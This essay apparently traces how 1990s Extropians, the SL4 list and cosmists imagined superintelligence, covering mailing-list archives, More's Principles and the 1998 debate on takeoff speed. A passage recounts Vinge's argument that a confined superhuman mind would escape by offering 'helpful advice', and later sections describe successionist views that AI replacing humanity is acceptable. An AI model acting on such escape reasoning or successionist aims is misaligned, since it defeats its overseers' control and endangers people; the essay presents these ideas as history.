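# Extropians, Cosmists, Memeticists and the Church of Virus: How Early Movements Imagined Superintelligence and What AI Safety Kept

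## The groups, their mailing lists and the records they left

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all kinds of thinking. In the 1990s few universities or companies gave much thought to what such a mind would do. A few small groups discussed the question, mostly by email, and many of their members belonged to several of the groups. Most were transhumanists, who held that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. They disagreed about much else. Some expected a superintelligence to be humanity's heir, others a kind of god, and others a lethal threat. Some hoped to become superintelligent themselves.

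AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, later drew some of its people and vocabulary from these groups. People disagree about how much it drew, and their arguments rely heavily on a few large email archives that have some inconvenient gaps.

### Cryonics, space colonies and Timothy Leary

The oldest strand is cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), an anthropologist's encyclopedia entry, starts with the biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the term "transhumanism" in 1957, and then turns to Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1965), Ettinger argued for freezing and asked whether a mind could continue in a machine. His next book, in 1972, introduced the word "transhuman" to the people who wanted to live forever. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-born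 writer who renamed himself FM-2030, popularised the word further through books, television and university teaching.

Space enthusiasts made up the other half of the early audience. In the 1970s, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building large colonies in orbit, and admirers in Tucson, Arizona, set up the L-5 Society to promote the plan.

Timothy Leary, a psychologist who became famous in the 1960s for advocating LSD, combined space migration, intelligence increase and life extension in a programme he called SMI²LE. He worked it out in prison in the 1970s, and The Outline, an online magazine, traces its first publication to his book *Terra II* (1974). By 1977, in *Neuropolitics*, he was presenting the three aims as the "tactics of evolution", and one chapter of that book was reprinted from the L-5 Society's newsletter. He did not claim to have invented the space part, and in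 *Space Migration*, a talk in Tucson, he told his audience that he was acting as an agent of the L-5 Society and of O'Neill. According to McCray's *Timothy Leary SMI²LEs at Carl Sagan* (2013), O'Neill took care to keep his distance and mostly ignored Leary.

Two features of Leary's programme, distrust of the state and elitism, reappear in later arguments. In *Timothy Leary's New Trip*, the libertarian magazine Reason interviewed him about space colonies outside government control. Philosophy for Life's *Timothy Leary's psychedelic eugenics*, a hostile account, describes him ranking people in a genetic hierarchy in his prison books, with most of humanity less evolved than himself.

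Leary's influence on the groups that followed is harder to establish. Eloff's opinion essay *Leary, Mondo2000, and TESCREAL* draws "a pretty direct line" from him through Mondo 2000, a Californian magazine of technology and psychedelia, to the Extropians of the 1990s, but its evidence is mostly that the themes match. Max More, who co-founded the Extropian movement, was vaguer about his own path. In Futures Podcast's *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More*, he said he took up life extension in his early teens but was not sure why, and he mentioned Robert Heinlein's science fiction. The connection through people is firmer than the one through ideas, since Farman reports that many people from the circle around the L-5 Society later joined More's institute.

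### The Extropians

More was a British philosopher, born Max O'Connor, who had moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow (also an adopted name) launched a magazine called *Extropy*. The title was a made-up opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The libertarian, technology-loving transhumanists who gathered around the magazine were called Extropians. *The Subculture*, an online history, says they grew from a few dozen to only a couple of hundred people. It also says that More, Morrow and FM-2030 founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. The Extropians had their own handshake and sometimes came to events dressed as space colonists.

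*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, described the Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. One member was choosing the body he would live in after moving his mind into a computer. The Extropians' own magazine was more sober. One issue from the early 1990s included articles by the roboticist Hans Moravec on minds in cyberspace and the cryptographer Hal Finney on electronic cash, along with a review of a technical book on molecular machinery. Max More also wrote a set of Extropian Principles, which he revised as the movement went on.

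The institute also ran conferences. In *CONF/ORG*, Chislenko (1996) asked the cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to protect privacy with encryption, about a date for the third conference, evidently expecting some of them to come. The fifth had the inventor Ray Kurzweil as keynote speaker, with a talk called "The Singularity Is Near", according to Extropy Institute's *Support our future*.

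The email list mattered most in the long run. Perry Metzger started it and soon handed it over; Finney joined in August 1991. Its subscribers over the years included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught teenager. The institute closed in 2006, when its board declared the mission "essentially completed". Farman puts the closure before 1998, which cannot be right because the institute was still lending its chat server to another list in February 2002.

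### Memeticists, the Church of Virus and the cosmists

In 1976 Richard Dawkins defined a meme as an idea or habit that copies itself from mind to mind, and memetics is the study of memes. The word was still countercultural in 1990, when Mondo 2000 promised "Screaming Memes" on its cover. The magazine's editor, R.U. Sirius, later recalled the term as close to a secret code among readers. A loose circle of people interested in memetics formed online during the 1990s, and some of them were also Extropians.

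David McFadzean is the clearest case of overlap between the groups. He founded the Church of Virus, a mid-1990s internet religion built on memetic ideas. He was also the Extropy Institute's list administrator, and from July 1996 the Extropians list ran on a server he managed, as More (1996) told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles*.

Different people have used "Cosmist" to mean different things. The Russian cosmists were followers and successors of Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian who taught that humanity's common task was to raise the dead and settle the universe. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, used "Cosmists" for people who would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction. Ben Goertzel, also an AI researcher and a participant in the lists, published his own version of cosmism in 2010. These were three bodies of thought rather than organized groups,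 and only Goertzel's came directly out of the mailing lists.

### From the Extropians list to SL4

By 1999 some Extropians wanted less talk, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a new mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who meant to bring about the Singularity (the expected arrival of smarter-than-human minds) rather than wait for it. In the charter, he called the Extropians list the new list's parent "as much as anything" but complained that it had too little discussion of what to do now, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. New members needed his approval. He said openly that he would relax the standards for rich people, because the movement had plenty of intelligent people but not much money.

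The charter gives the launch date as Sunday 11 March 1999, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats it. But Yudkowsky posted the announcement on 5 April and asked people to hold their messages until 11 April. Since 11 April was a Sunday and 11 March was a Thursday, the April date must be correct.

In September 1999 Yudkowsky, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the Extropians how their institute and the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, had got their founders, funders and charters. He added that readers could guess why he wanted to know. The first message on SL4, another of his mailing lists, went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much strange future technology a person could think about calmly. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins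 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Timelines gives its stated purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be and stay benevolent.

SL4 was run in a different spirit from its parent list. Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that it was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and it gave priority to advanced subjects over repeated discussion of the basics. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written by a member of both lists, describes the main topic as whether a human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous.

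### The ideas they had in common

Nearly everyone on these lists knew an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

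Good's argument does not show that repeated redesign would lead to an "explosion". If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits inside two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, progress keeps slowing down. People on the lists argued for years about which would happen.

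The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the Singularity. By his account, he first wrote about it in print in January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, is the version people usually cite. In it he described four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that is "awake", a large network that wakes up along with its users, a very close link between person and computer, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought existing models of the future would be useless after that, much as an animal's experience is no guide to human affairs.

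Two of Vinge's arguments became standard. The first is that nobody can stop the development of superhuman machines, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. The second is that such machines can't be reliably controlled. Drexler had suggested confining a superhuman machine and examining its results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. He argued that building strict rules into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals. The prisoner in his example has only "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed. A strongly superhuman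 mind would differ from a human one in kind, as a person's mind differs from a dog's however fast the dog thinks.

He was less certain of the Singularity than his reputation suggests, and he acknowledged in the paper that it might never come. One possible reason was that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the hardware of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building an AI from scratch.

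A slightly changed version of Vinge's paper ran the same year in *Whole Earth Review*, a successor to Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, which had been a standard reference for the communes of the late 1960s. The paper reached aerospace engineers and the old counterculture within months of each other. This is good evidence of who read Vinge, though we can't infer much from it about where he got his ideas.

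The Extropians' vision of the future also included uploading and nanotechnology. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer and running it there. In Moravec's best-known version, from *Mind Children* (1988), a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and simulates it. The surgeon checks with the conscious patient that the simulation behaves the same, then removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. Nanotechnology, as Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), meant machines that build things atom by atom. The Extropians thought it made the rest of their vision plausible, because machines that small might repair a frozen body or map a brain.

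The Singularitarians added the concept of a "seed AI", which Yudkowsky defined in a submission to a Foresight Institute news page (2000) as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. The idea turns Good's argument into an engineering plan. Builders would only have to produce an AI good enough at programming to start improving itself, rather than build a superintelligence directly.

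### What survives of the lists

The Extropians list was private for its first five years. Harvey Newstrom, an early member, recalled that subscribers paid to belong and could not copy posts to outsiders. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, described the rule as requiring an author's permission to forward a message. A public archive would have meant asking every author, so Freeman judged anything of value from those years "essentially lost". More replied the next day, agreeing that one purpose had been to let people speak without their employers finding out, and denying that there was any secret about it.

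In late July 1996 the list moved to McFadzean's server and a public archive began. Anyone can read its posts from 1996 and 1997, though later readers have sometimes dated the end of the private period to 1998.

It is less clear what happened to the posts from the first five years. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, said that no archive of them existed. When Newstrom told Yudkowsky the same in June 1999, Yudkowsky protested that this was worse than the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More replied that he had practically all of the list since 1991 or 1992, and believed at least a couple of others did too. He had probably meant in 1996 that there was no public archive. Finney was also rereading his own old copies in August 1999. The early posts may well survive on private disks, but they are not in the public archive.

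Stray records of the Extropians list also turn up elsewhere. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, Wilson (1994) forwarded a report to the cypherpunks that counted 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June 1994, which the report gave as about three a day. He was joking about how quiet the list had become, so these figures are a poor guide to its usual traffic.

The public archive is far bigger. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been on the list, copied it to a new host because the original site blocked search engines. In 2026 a programmer working with the AI model Claude built a searchable interface, announced in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. It first held 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Adding the successor list, which is still running, brought the total to 256,000 over twenty years. There is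 a gap of about a year and a half between the two lists, and most of the web links in the old posts are dead.

The other records are patchier:

- SL4's archive was still online in 2021, though Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, was offering to pay for a readable copy. One volunteer's attempt produced a single 128-megabyte page that crashed his browser. The contents are uneven as well. When a member circulated the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that new technologies might extinguish humanity, Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a technology company, answered with a plan that relied on technology his own firm was developing.
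- The Singularitarian list's charter asked members not to quote any post unless its author had marked it public, which leaves a poor prospect of reading the early planning.
- Deku-shrub, a transhumanist writer, has pieced together most of the issues of *Extropy* from 1988 to 1996. The institute's own website barely works.

Historians have covered the earlier part of the story better than the later. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows Brand and his circle from the communes to Wired magazine. Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* (2013) is about O'Neill and Drexler as scientists who promoted whole technological futures. Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) is a journalist's account of the cryonicists, space colonists and would-be uploaders just before the Extropians list began. Regis also profiled the Extropians for Wired in 1994. For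 SL4 and the Singularity Institute, readers depend much more on the participants' accounts.

### What an archive can establish about influence

A dated post is excellent evidence that someone had stated an idea by that day, and the replies identify people who had read it, but showing that the post influenced later work takes more evidence. *A double feature on the extropians* describes repeated surprise at how much of the modern debate about AI risk was already in the 1996 posts. The surprise is fair, but Good's idea of an intelligence explosion had been in print since 1965 and Vinge's case against confinement since 1993. A post from 1996 and a book from 2014 may resemble each other because both authors had read Vinge.

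Showing that one group influenced another, and didn't just resemble it, requires a citation, a person who belonged to both, or a statement from someone who was there. Yudkowsky's description of the Extropians list as a parent is about as good as such statements get, since he wrote it at the time about a list he was founding. *My Recollection* gives a similar account of SL4, but it was written more than twenty years after the events, and its author admits to being unsure of dates. An idea's first appearance in the public archive is also weak evidence that it originated on the list, because five years are missing and people also talked at conferences and in private mail.

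The posters expected researchers to search the archive one day. In December 1999 one of them, Spike Jones, imagined people of the distant future combing it for the first mention of some terrific idea, and Yudkowsky replied with a parody in which rival schools of scholars in the 623rd century dispute what Jones had meant. A more ordinary risk is that readers will credit the important ideas to the people who became famous, whether or not they had them first. Of some 2,000 authors, perhaps a few dozen later became well known, and people search the archive for their names.

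## The Extropian view: people should become the superintelligence

Max More thought of superintelligence as something people would grow into. In *From Human to Posthuman*, an essay in the German online magazine Telepolis, he suggested that humanity's time was almost up because people would transcend their humanity rather than destroy themselves. He called people partway through this change "transhuman" and the beings they would become "posthuman".

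Extropians argued that people have long added to their intelligence through language, writing and computers, and that drugs, implants and eventually uploading would continue the process. If each person is free to choose which additions to try, most experiments will be small, the failures will mostly hurt people who accepted the risk, and everyone else can copy what works. Nobody has to know in advance what the best kind of mind is. Max More thought nobody could, because millions of people each hold a small piece of the necessary knowledge and no committee can collect it. He opposed central economic planning for the same reason. On this view, the result would be a great many enhanced people who trade and argue with one another. We would have little reason to fear them, since they would be us or our children, or to worship them, since they would have used methods open to anyone.

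The Extropian view depends mainly on the assumptions that people will improve about as fast as machines do and that no single experiment will be bad enough to end the whole process. Max More defended the assumption about speed at some length in 1998. He said much less about the danger of one fatal experiment, beyond a general preference for developing powerful technologies carefully.

### The Principles of Extropy

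More kept revising the Principles, a short statement of shared attitudes, for more than a decade. In August 1996 Finney found a message from More in the list's early posts about the Principles as they stood in about 1991. That version had no principle about technology or markets, but it included one called Cooperative Diversity. Finney thought that might have been a better name than its replacement, Spontaneous Order. He wrote that everything that happens without a miracle is spontaneous in some sense, so governments could count as spontaneous orders too.

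Spontaneous Order was one of the principles by August 1992, in a version the Lifeboat Foundation has put online. The first principle in that version, Boundless Expansion, still included the pursuit of "personal power" and "infinite existence".

The version More posted to the list in July 1996 had five principles. Boundless Expansion now meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and spreading into the universe. Self-Transformation meant moral, mental and physical improvement, with uploading as one possible method. Dynamic Optimism meant acting on positive expectations. Intelligent Technology meant using science to overcome the limits people inherit from biology and culture, and eventually "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". Spontaneous Order meant preferring self-organising systems, above all free markets, to planned ones. More's politics were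 then close to anarchism. He listed democracy alongside tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as things humanity was leaving behind, in favour of independent agents who coordinate through trade.

In August 1996 More was already planning a rewrite that might include a broader principle, called Limitless Improvement or something similar, to absorb Self-Transformation. Two years later, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the list to criticise the new draft and explained that he wanted a slightly more sober style "without losing all of its original spirit".

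The changes affected substance as well as style. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) replaced Spontaneous Order with three principles, Open Society, Self-Direction and Rational Thinking, bringing the total to seven. He now favoured the rule of law and accepted many kinds of institution, including hierarchical ones, so long as people could leave them. He removed the line about evolving away from democracy, a sentence about some Extropians expecting a Singularity, and the passage recommending research on uploading. He also changed "unlimited" lifespan to "indefinite". In 1996 he had written that people would merge with their technology, but now he wrote that they would integrate it "into ourselves", which makes it clearer that people should be in charge.

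The Extropians renamed their principle of Boundless Expansion to Perpetual Progress. More (2012) recalled in *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress* that the old name had made some people think Extropians wanted to pave over everything in the universe.

Walker (2000) objected to the new version in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, telling the list that she had been chanting the old principles for years and now felt like a fool. She was especially unhappy that More had changed Dynamic Optimism to Practical Optimism, because practical optimism "is not going to get us into space".

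The next version, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), was tamer still. It explained what "extropy means" instead of what "Extropians" believe. More warned readers that his "we" did not refer to any group, and added that the world did not need "another totalistic dogma". According to *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, an essay on the website of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, this version is still the current one.

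The revisions removed most of the statements that events could have proved wrong. The 2003 text doesn't mention the Singularity or predict that markets will replace states. Its list of important coming technologies even omits "artificial intelligence", which More had included in his earlier lists. These changes made the Principles easier to agree with, but no longer much use to anyone who wanted to know what to do about superintelligence.

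### Transhumanism in place of religion

More's essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" (1990) presented transhumanism as a philosophy of life, and therefore a competitor to religion. He conceded that religions give people meaning and purpose, which atheists don't replace if they only refute religion. Transhumanism was supposed to provide both, with endless improvement as the purpose.

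More's main complaint about religion was that faith makes people passive. In 1996 he explained that someone with faith in a better future expects an outside force to provide it, whether God, the State or visiting extraterrestrials. In return, the believer has to hold fixed beliefs, and so stops learning. An optimist in More's sense expects things to go well only because people will work to make that happen.

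The same complaint applies to anyone who waits for a kindly superintelligence to fix the world, and Extropians later quarreled over "Singularity-worship". It's harder to say whether the complaint is true, since many believers have been extremely energetic and More gave no evidence that faith usually has the effect he described. His remedy also had a drawback. The 1996 Principles told Extropians to dismiss gloom and accused some environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe, but people who learn to treat warnings as a character flaw may be slow to notice when a warning is correct.

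More's opposition to religion softened with age. In his 2012 talk, he told the Mormon Transhumanist Association that twenty years earlier he would have wanted religion kept out of transhumanism. By 2012 he liked many religious people he knew, and he preferred that they combine the two. Carmichael, who interviewed him for the online magazine Inverse, reported his view that transhumanists could have all the benefits of religion without the supernatural.

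More still discouraged talk of people, or their machines, becoming gods, because he thought a god was too modest an ambition. Following the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, he described God as a projection of human abilities, such as knowledge and goodness, raised to a maximum. But if progress never ends, people will keep revising their idea of the maximum, and an ideal conceived by a three-pound human brain is unlikely to be final. More thought science fiction had imagined the alternatives better than theology had.

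### Can a person understand a posthuman?

The Extropians debated these ideas most carefully in September 1998, starting two days after More posted his draft of version 3.0. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it, and 13 did, including More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. I. J. Good, Drexler, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to every commentator, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list.

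Vinge had called the world after the Singularity "unknowable", and had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. If this is right, More's position is hard to defend, because nobody can sensibly plan to become something they know nothing about. Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people, and that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to think past it.

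Finney challenged a popular form of the analogy, in which posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects. According to this analogy, people will presumably understand nothing about posthuman society, just as insects understand nothing about human society. He first pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything at all and may be more like small robots. If so, their failure to understand humans isn't evidence of a gap between lower and higher minds.

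To repair the analogy, Finney looked to the rough model of the world that insects do have. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and reacts to its own hunger, so evolution must have given it such a model. The fair test is whether the model, within the things it covers, works as well on humans as on everything else. He thought it did. Butterflies avoid humans as they would any large animal, and some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without any idea of what people are thinking.

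He concluded that humans might predict some simple facts about posthumans that human concepts can express, while missing nearly everything about their inner lives. He had in mind predictions like Hanson's, which reasoned from evolution and competition.

Finney's argument refutes the claim that superintelligence is unknowable. But it is less comforting than it looks, because he chose insects that had prospered. An insect can be right about people nearly every day and still fail to predict what matters most to it, such as someone spraying a cockroach with insecticide or ploughing up a butterfly's meadow.

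Hanson's own objection was that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. Humans have general language and a science of minds, and he saw no reason why someone couldn't explain a posthuman's concepts to them. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He fell back on the weaker claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, though he still intuitively favoured the stronger one. He even found it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person, with vastly better intuition working underneath it.

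### How fast would it happen?

The remaining question was timing, which Hanson (1998) called the central issue in *Singularity*. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that humanity's descendants might be unimaginable in a billion years. Vinge was proposing that the same change would take only a few years and happen some time in the next few decades.

More was sure that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. Humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not worked out how to make anyone dramatically smarter. Faster thinking alone would not be enough either, and More could cite Vinge's own example of a dog that thinks very fast but still can't reason like a human.

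He also doubted that one superintelligence could transform the world overnight. It would need money and people's cooperation, and it would have to wait for the results of experiments and work mostly at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before the benefits appeared in their productivity. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought the most likely route to superintelligence was closer integration of people with machines. In that case, superintelligence could spread quickly to many people.

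Hanson criticized the reasoning behind the intelligence explosion. He wrote that it assumes making yourself 1% smarter stays equally hard however smart you become. As a made-up example, suppose the first 1% takes 100 days. If a smarter mind works proportionally faster and the next 1% is no harder, each round is slightly shorter than the last, and infinitely many rounds fit into 10,100 days (100 × (1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + …)), or about 28 years. If each 1% is also 1% harder than the one before, every round takes 100 days, and intelligence grows at a steady rate of just under 4% a year.

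Hanson thought people would use up the easy improvements early. Schools teach the most valuable things first, so later years add less. Computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, because chips had become harder to design.

He also had two objections from economic history. Growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains had not become faster. And over the last century computers had become far faster without much effect on growth. Finney replied that many things affect growth, and that there might not have been enough computing power yet for it to matter. On current trends, he said, computers would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades. Hanson answered that this might mean computing power doubling about every two years, and he wasn't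 sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But an economy that doubled every two years would grow by 41% a year, which most people would consider fast.

Yudkowsky had written that once computers did the research, the doubling time for computer speed would shrink from two years to one, then to six months, and so on to infinity. Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without shortening the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that the example was only meant to illustrate feedback, and that when technology can improve intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how much progress there has already been. He also said that, given a Manhattan Project and as much computing power as one human brain, he could build an intelligence with superhuman technological abilities within five years, but this did not give Hanson the argument he wanted, one he could check.

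Yudkowsky answered More and Hanson at greater length on a web page called *Singularity Analysis*, where he reasoned from the design of a particular seed AI. The idea of a seed AI does expose a weakness in More's comparison with cognitive scientists, because a program with access to its own code might be able to change itself and test the result the same afternoon, which cognitive scientists cannot do with their own brains.

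Vinge still expected a very fast transition, mainly because of an analogy. Natural selection tests things in the real world, people test them in their heads thousands of times faster, and he expected computers to be faster still. On 15 September he ranked the possibilities, putting a very rapid takeoff through widely distributed computing first. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity at all, because software would become too complicated to manage. Amplified human intelligence, the route closest to More's, tied for third.

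Vinge offered a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept writing software by conventional engineering, he would bet on the complexity barrier. If the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, biology-like methods, and people began describing them in animal terms, the Singularity was probably on its way. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train rather than write line by line, so the change in methods he described has happened, somewhat later than the ten or fifteen years he suggested.

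Hanson gave up on 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast.

### If the machines get ahead

More's plan works best if the transition is slow, but so far machines have improved much faster than people. AI systems now do work that required trained professionals a few years ago, while brain implants are still used mainly to help people with serious medical conditions, and nobody has uploaded a human being. More and Hanson were right that AI would have to develop within the ordinary economy, with its investors and shortages, but this didn't slow AI enough to give people time to enhance themselves.

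Merging is the obvious answer, since a person who is part machine can share in the machine's progress, but the human part contributes a smaller share as the machine improves. If a brain and its attached computer begin as equals and the computer's ability doubles every year, the brain contributes about a thousandth of the total after ten years. Whether the combination still acts for the person then depends almost entirely on the computer's goals, so merging for safety requires a trustworthy AI first, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

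It is also unclear whether a person who became a superintelligence would still be the same person. Vinge said that to live for a million or a billion years he would have to become something much greater than himself. He didn't object to that, but he warned the list that minds which can copy, split and join their parts might have no lasting self, which made it hard to see the change as "us" moving on to better things. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, recommended giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of yourself as a process. That may be good advice, but it gives up much of what someone who joined the movement to avoid dying had hoped for.

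A fast transition also undermines the case for free experiment. More wanted each person to judge the risks for themselves, which is reasonable for an untested drug that harms only the person who takes it. But a badly designed superintelligence could harm people who never agreed to the experiment, and there might be nobody left to copy the successful designs. More would reply that no single machine could get that far without cooperation. Vinge disagreed, and told another commentator, Gregory Benford, that superhumans would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people they left behind. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer", and feared that a sudden one during an arms race between states could cause extinction.

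One list member, den Otter, accepted that the winner might take everything and proposed to upload before anyone else could. The plan kept More's goal of becoming the superintelligence but dropped the group of equals that was supposed to make it safe.

### What survived

Merging with AI is still a popular answer to its dangers. Elon Musk has promoted Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded in 2016, partly as a way for people to keep up with AI. In January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The idea closely resembles the 1996 Principles, but it was also common in science fiction. Without a citation or a personal connection, the resemblance doesn't show that either man got it from the Extropians.

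Hanson's contributions are easier to trace because he kept working on them. In 1995 The Observer described him as the chief thinker among the magazine's contributors, with theories about uploading and a plan for an "ideas futures market" to speed up human thought. He developed the theories into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which uses ordinary economics to work out how a society of uploads would live. Markets of the kind he proposed are now called prediction markets. Traders bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. In October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in one of them, Polymarket. Much of the betting on such sites is about sport, which was not the main use Hanson planned.

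By 1998 More himself had dropped most of the anarchism. People who worry about AI have largely dropped it too, along with the duty to be optimistic. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they ask governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement. Not every former Extropian agrees with them, and a reunion debate in January 2026 was still about whether to build superintelligence or stop.

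## The successor view: cosmists and machines as humanity's heirs

Max More expected people to grow into superintelligence themselves. Other writers thought machines would become superintelligent first. Some of them saw these machines as humanity's heirs and thought people should be as glad of their success as parents are of a child's. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

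Some people who held the successor view, or something close to it, called themselves Cosmists, although the founder of Russian Cosmism hated the idea of one generation replacing another.

### The Russian cosmists

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) meant his "common task" of raising the dead literally, and *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as a research and development project. The project included space travel for practical reasons. According to *four short links intergalactic zombie agriculture* (2012), a blog post on Russian literature, Fedorov hoped to find elements in space that would advance the science of resurrection. The resurrected would also need other planets to live on.

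His reasons were moral. In *What Was Man Created For?*, which *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* excerpts in English, he wrote that every person is a child of "all the deceased fathers" and owes them something. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) traces his thinking to the famines of the late nineteenth century. Fedorov objected to progress itself, because each generation treats itself as better than its parents and lives off what they left behind. He called this "generational egoism" and "true hell". He thought the purpose of intelligence was to study nature as a force that kills people, and then to bring the dead back to life. A machine that surpassed its makers and left them dead would have been the worst kind of progress to him.

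Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, is much closer to modern successionism. He wrote *The Cosmic Philosophy* (Tsiolkovsky, 1981) in May 1935, shortly before he died, and a Soviet magazine first printed it 46 years later. He reasoned that an infinite universe must contain planets far older than Earth, with inhabitants far more advanced than humans. In his account, when these beings find a world of primitive animals, they destroy the animals as painlessly as they can and replace them with their own "perfect breed". Tsiolkovsky asked whether this was cruel and decided it was not, because otherwise the animals would go on tearing one another apart for millions of years. He thought the advanced beings leave Earth alone only because it is one of a few planets that may produce something unusually good.

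Tsiolkovsky's view of death made this easier to accept. He believed that all matter eventually becomes part of a living creature again, with no memory of its earlier lives or awareness of the time between them. He also believed that nearly all life in the universe is happy, so a dead person's atoms would probably become part of happy creatures. Fedorov wanted to bring particular people back, whereas Tsiolkovsky was content for their matter to become somebody else. If only the total amount of happy life matters, replacing one population with a happier one is no loss. Modern successionists often reason the same way, but Tsiolkovsky's superior beings were products of evolution and selective breeding, and he did not suggest that machines would take over.

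### De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis spent his career trying to build artificial brains, first in Japan and later in China. He coined the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine of godlike intelligence. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in 1989, he predicted that such machines would create the main political issue of the next century.

In *The Artilect War* (2008), de Garis predicts that humanity will split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to prevent it. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding to their own brains, which makes them roughly Extropians. The Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict, but the Terrans see no difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect and treat both as enemies.

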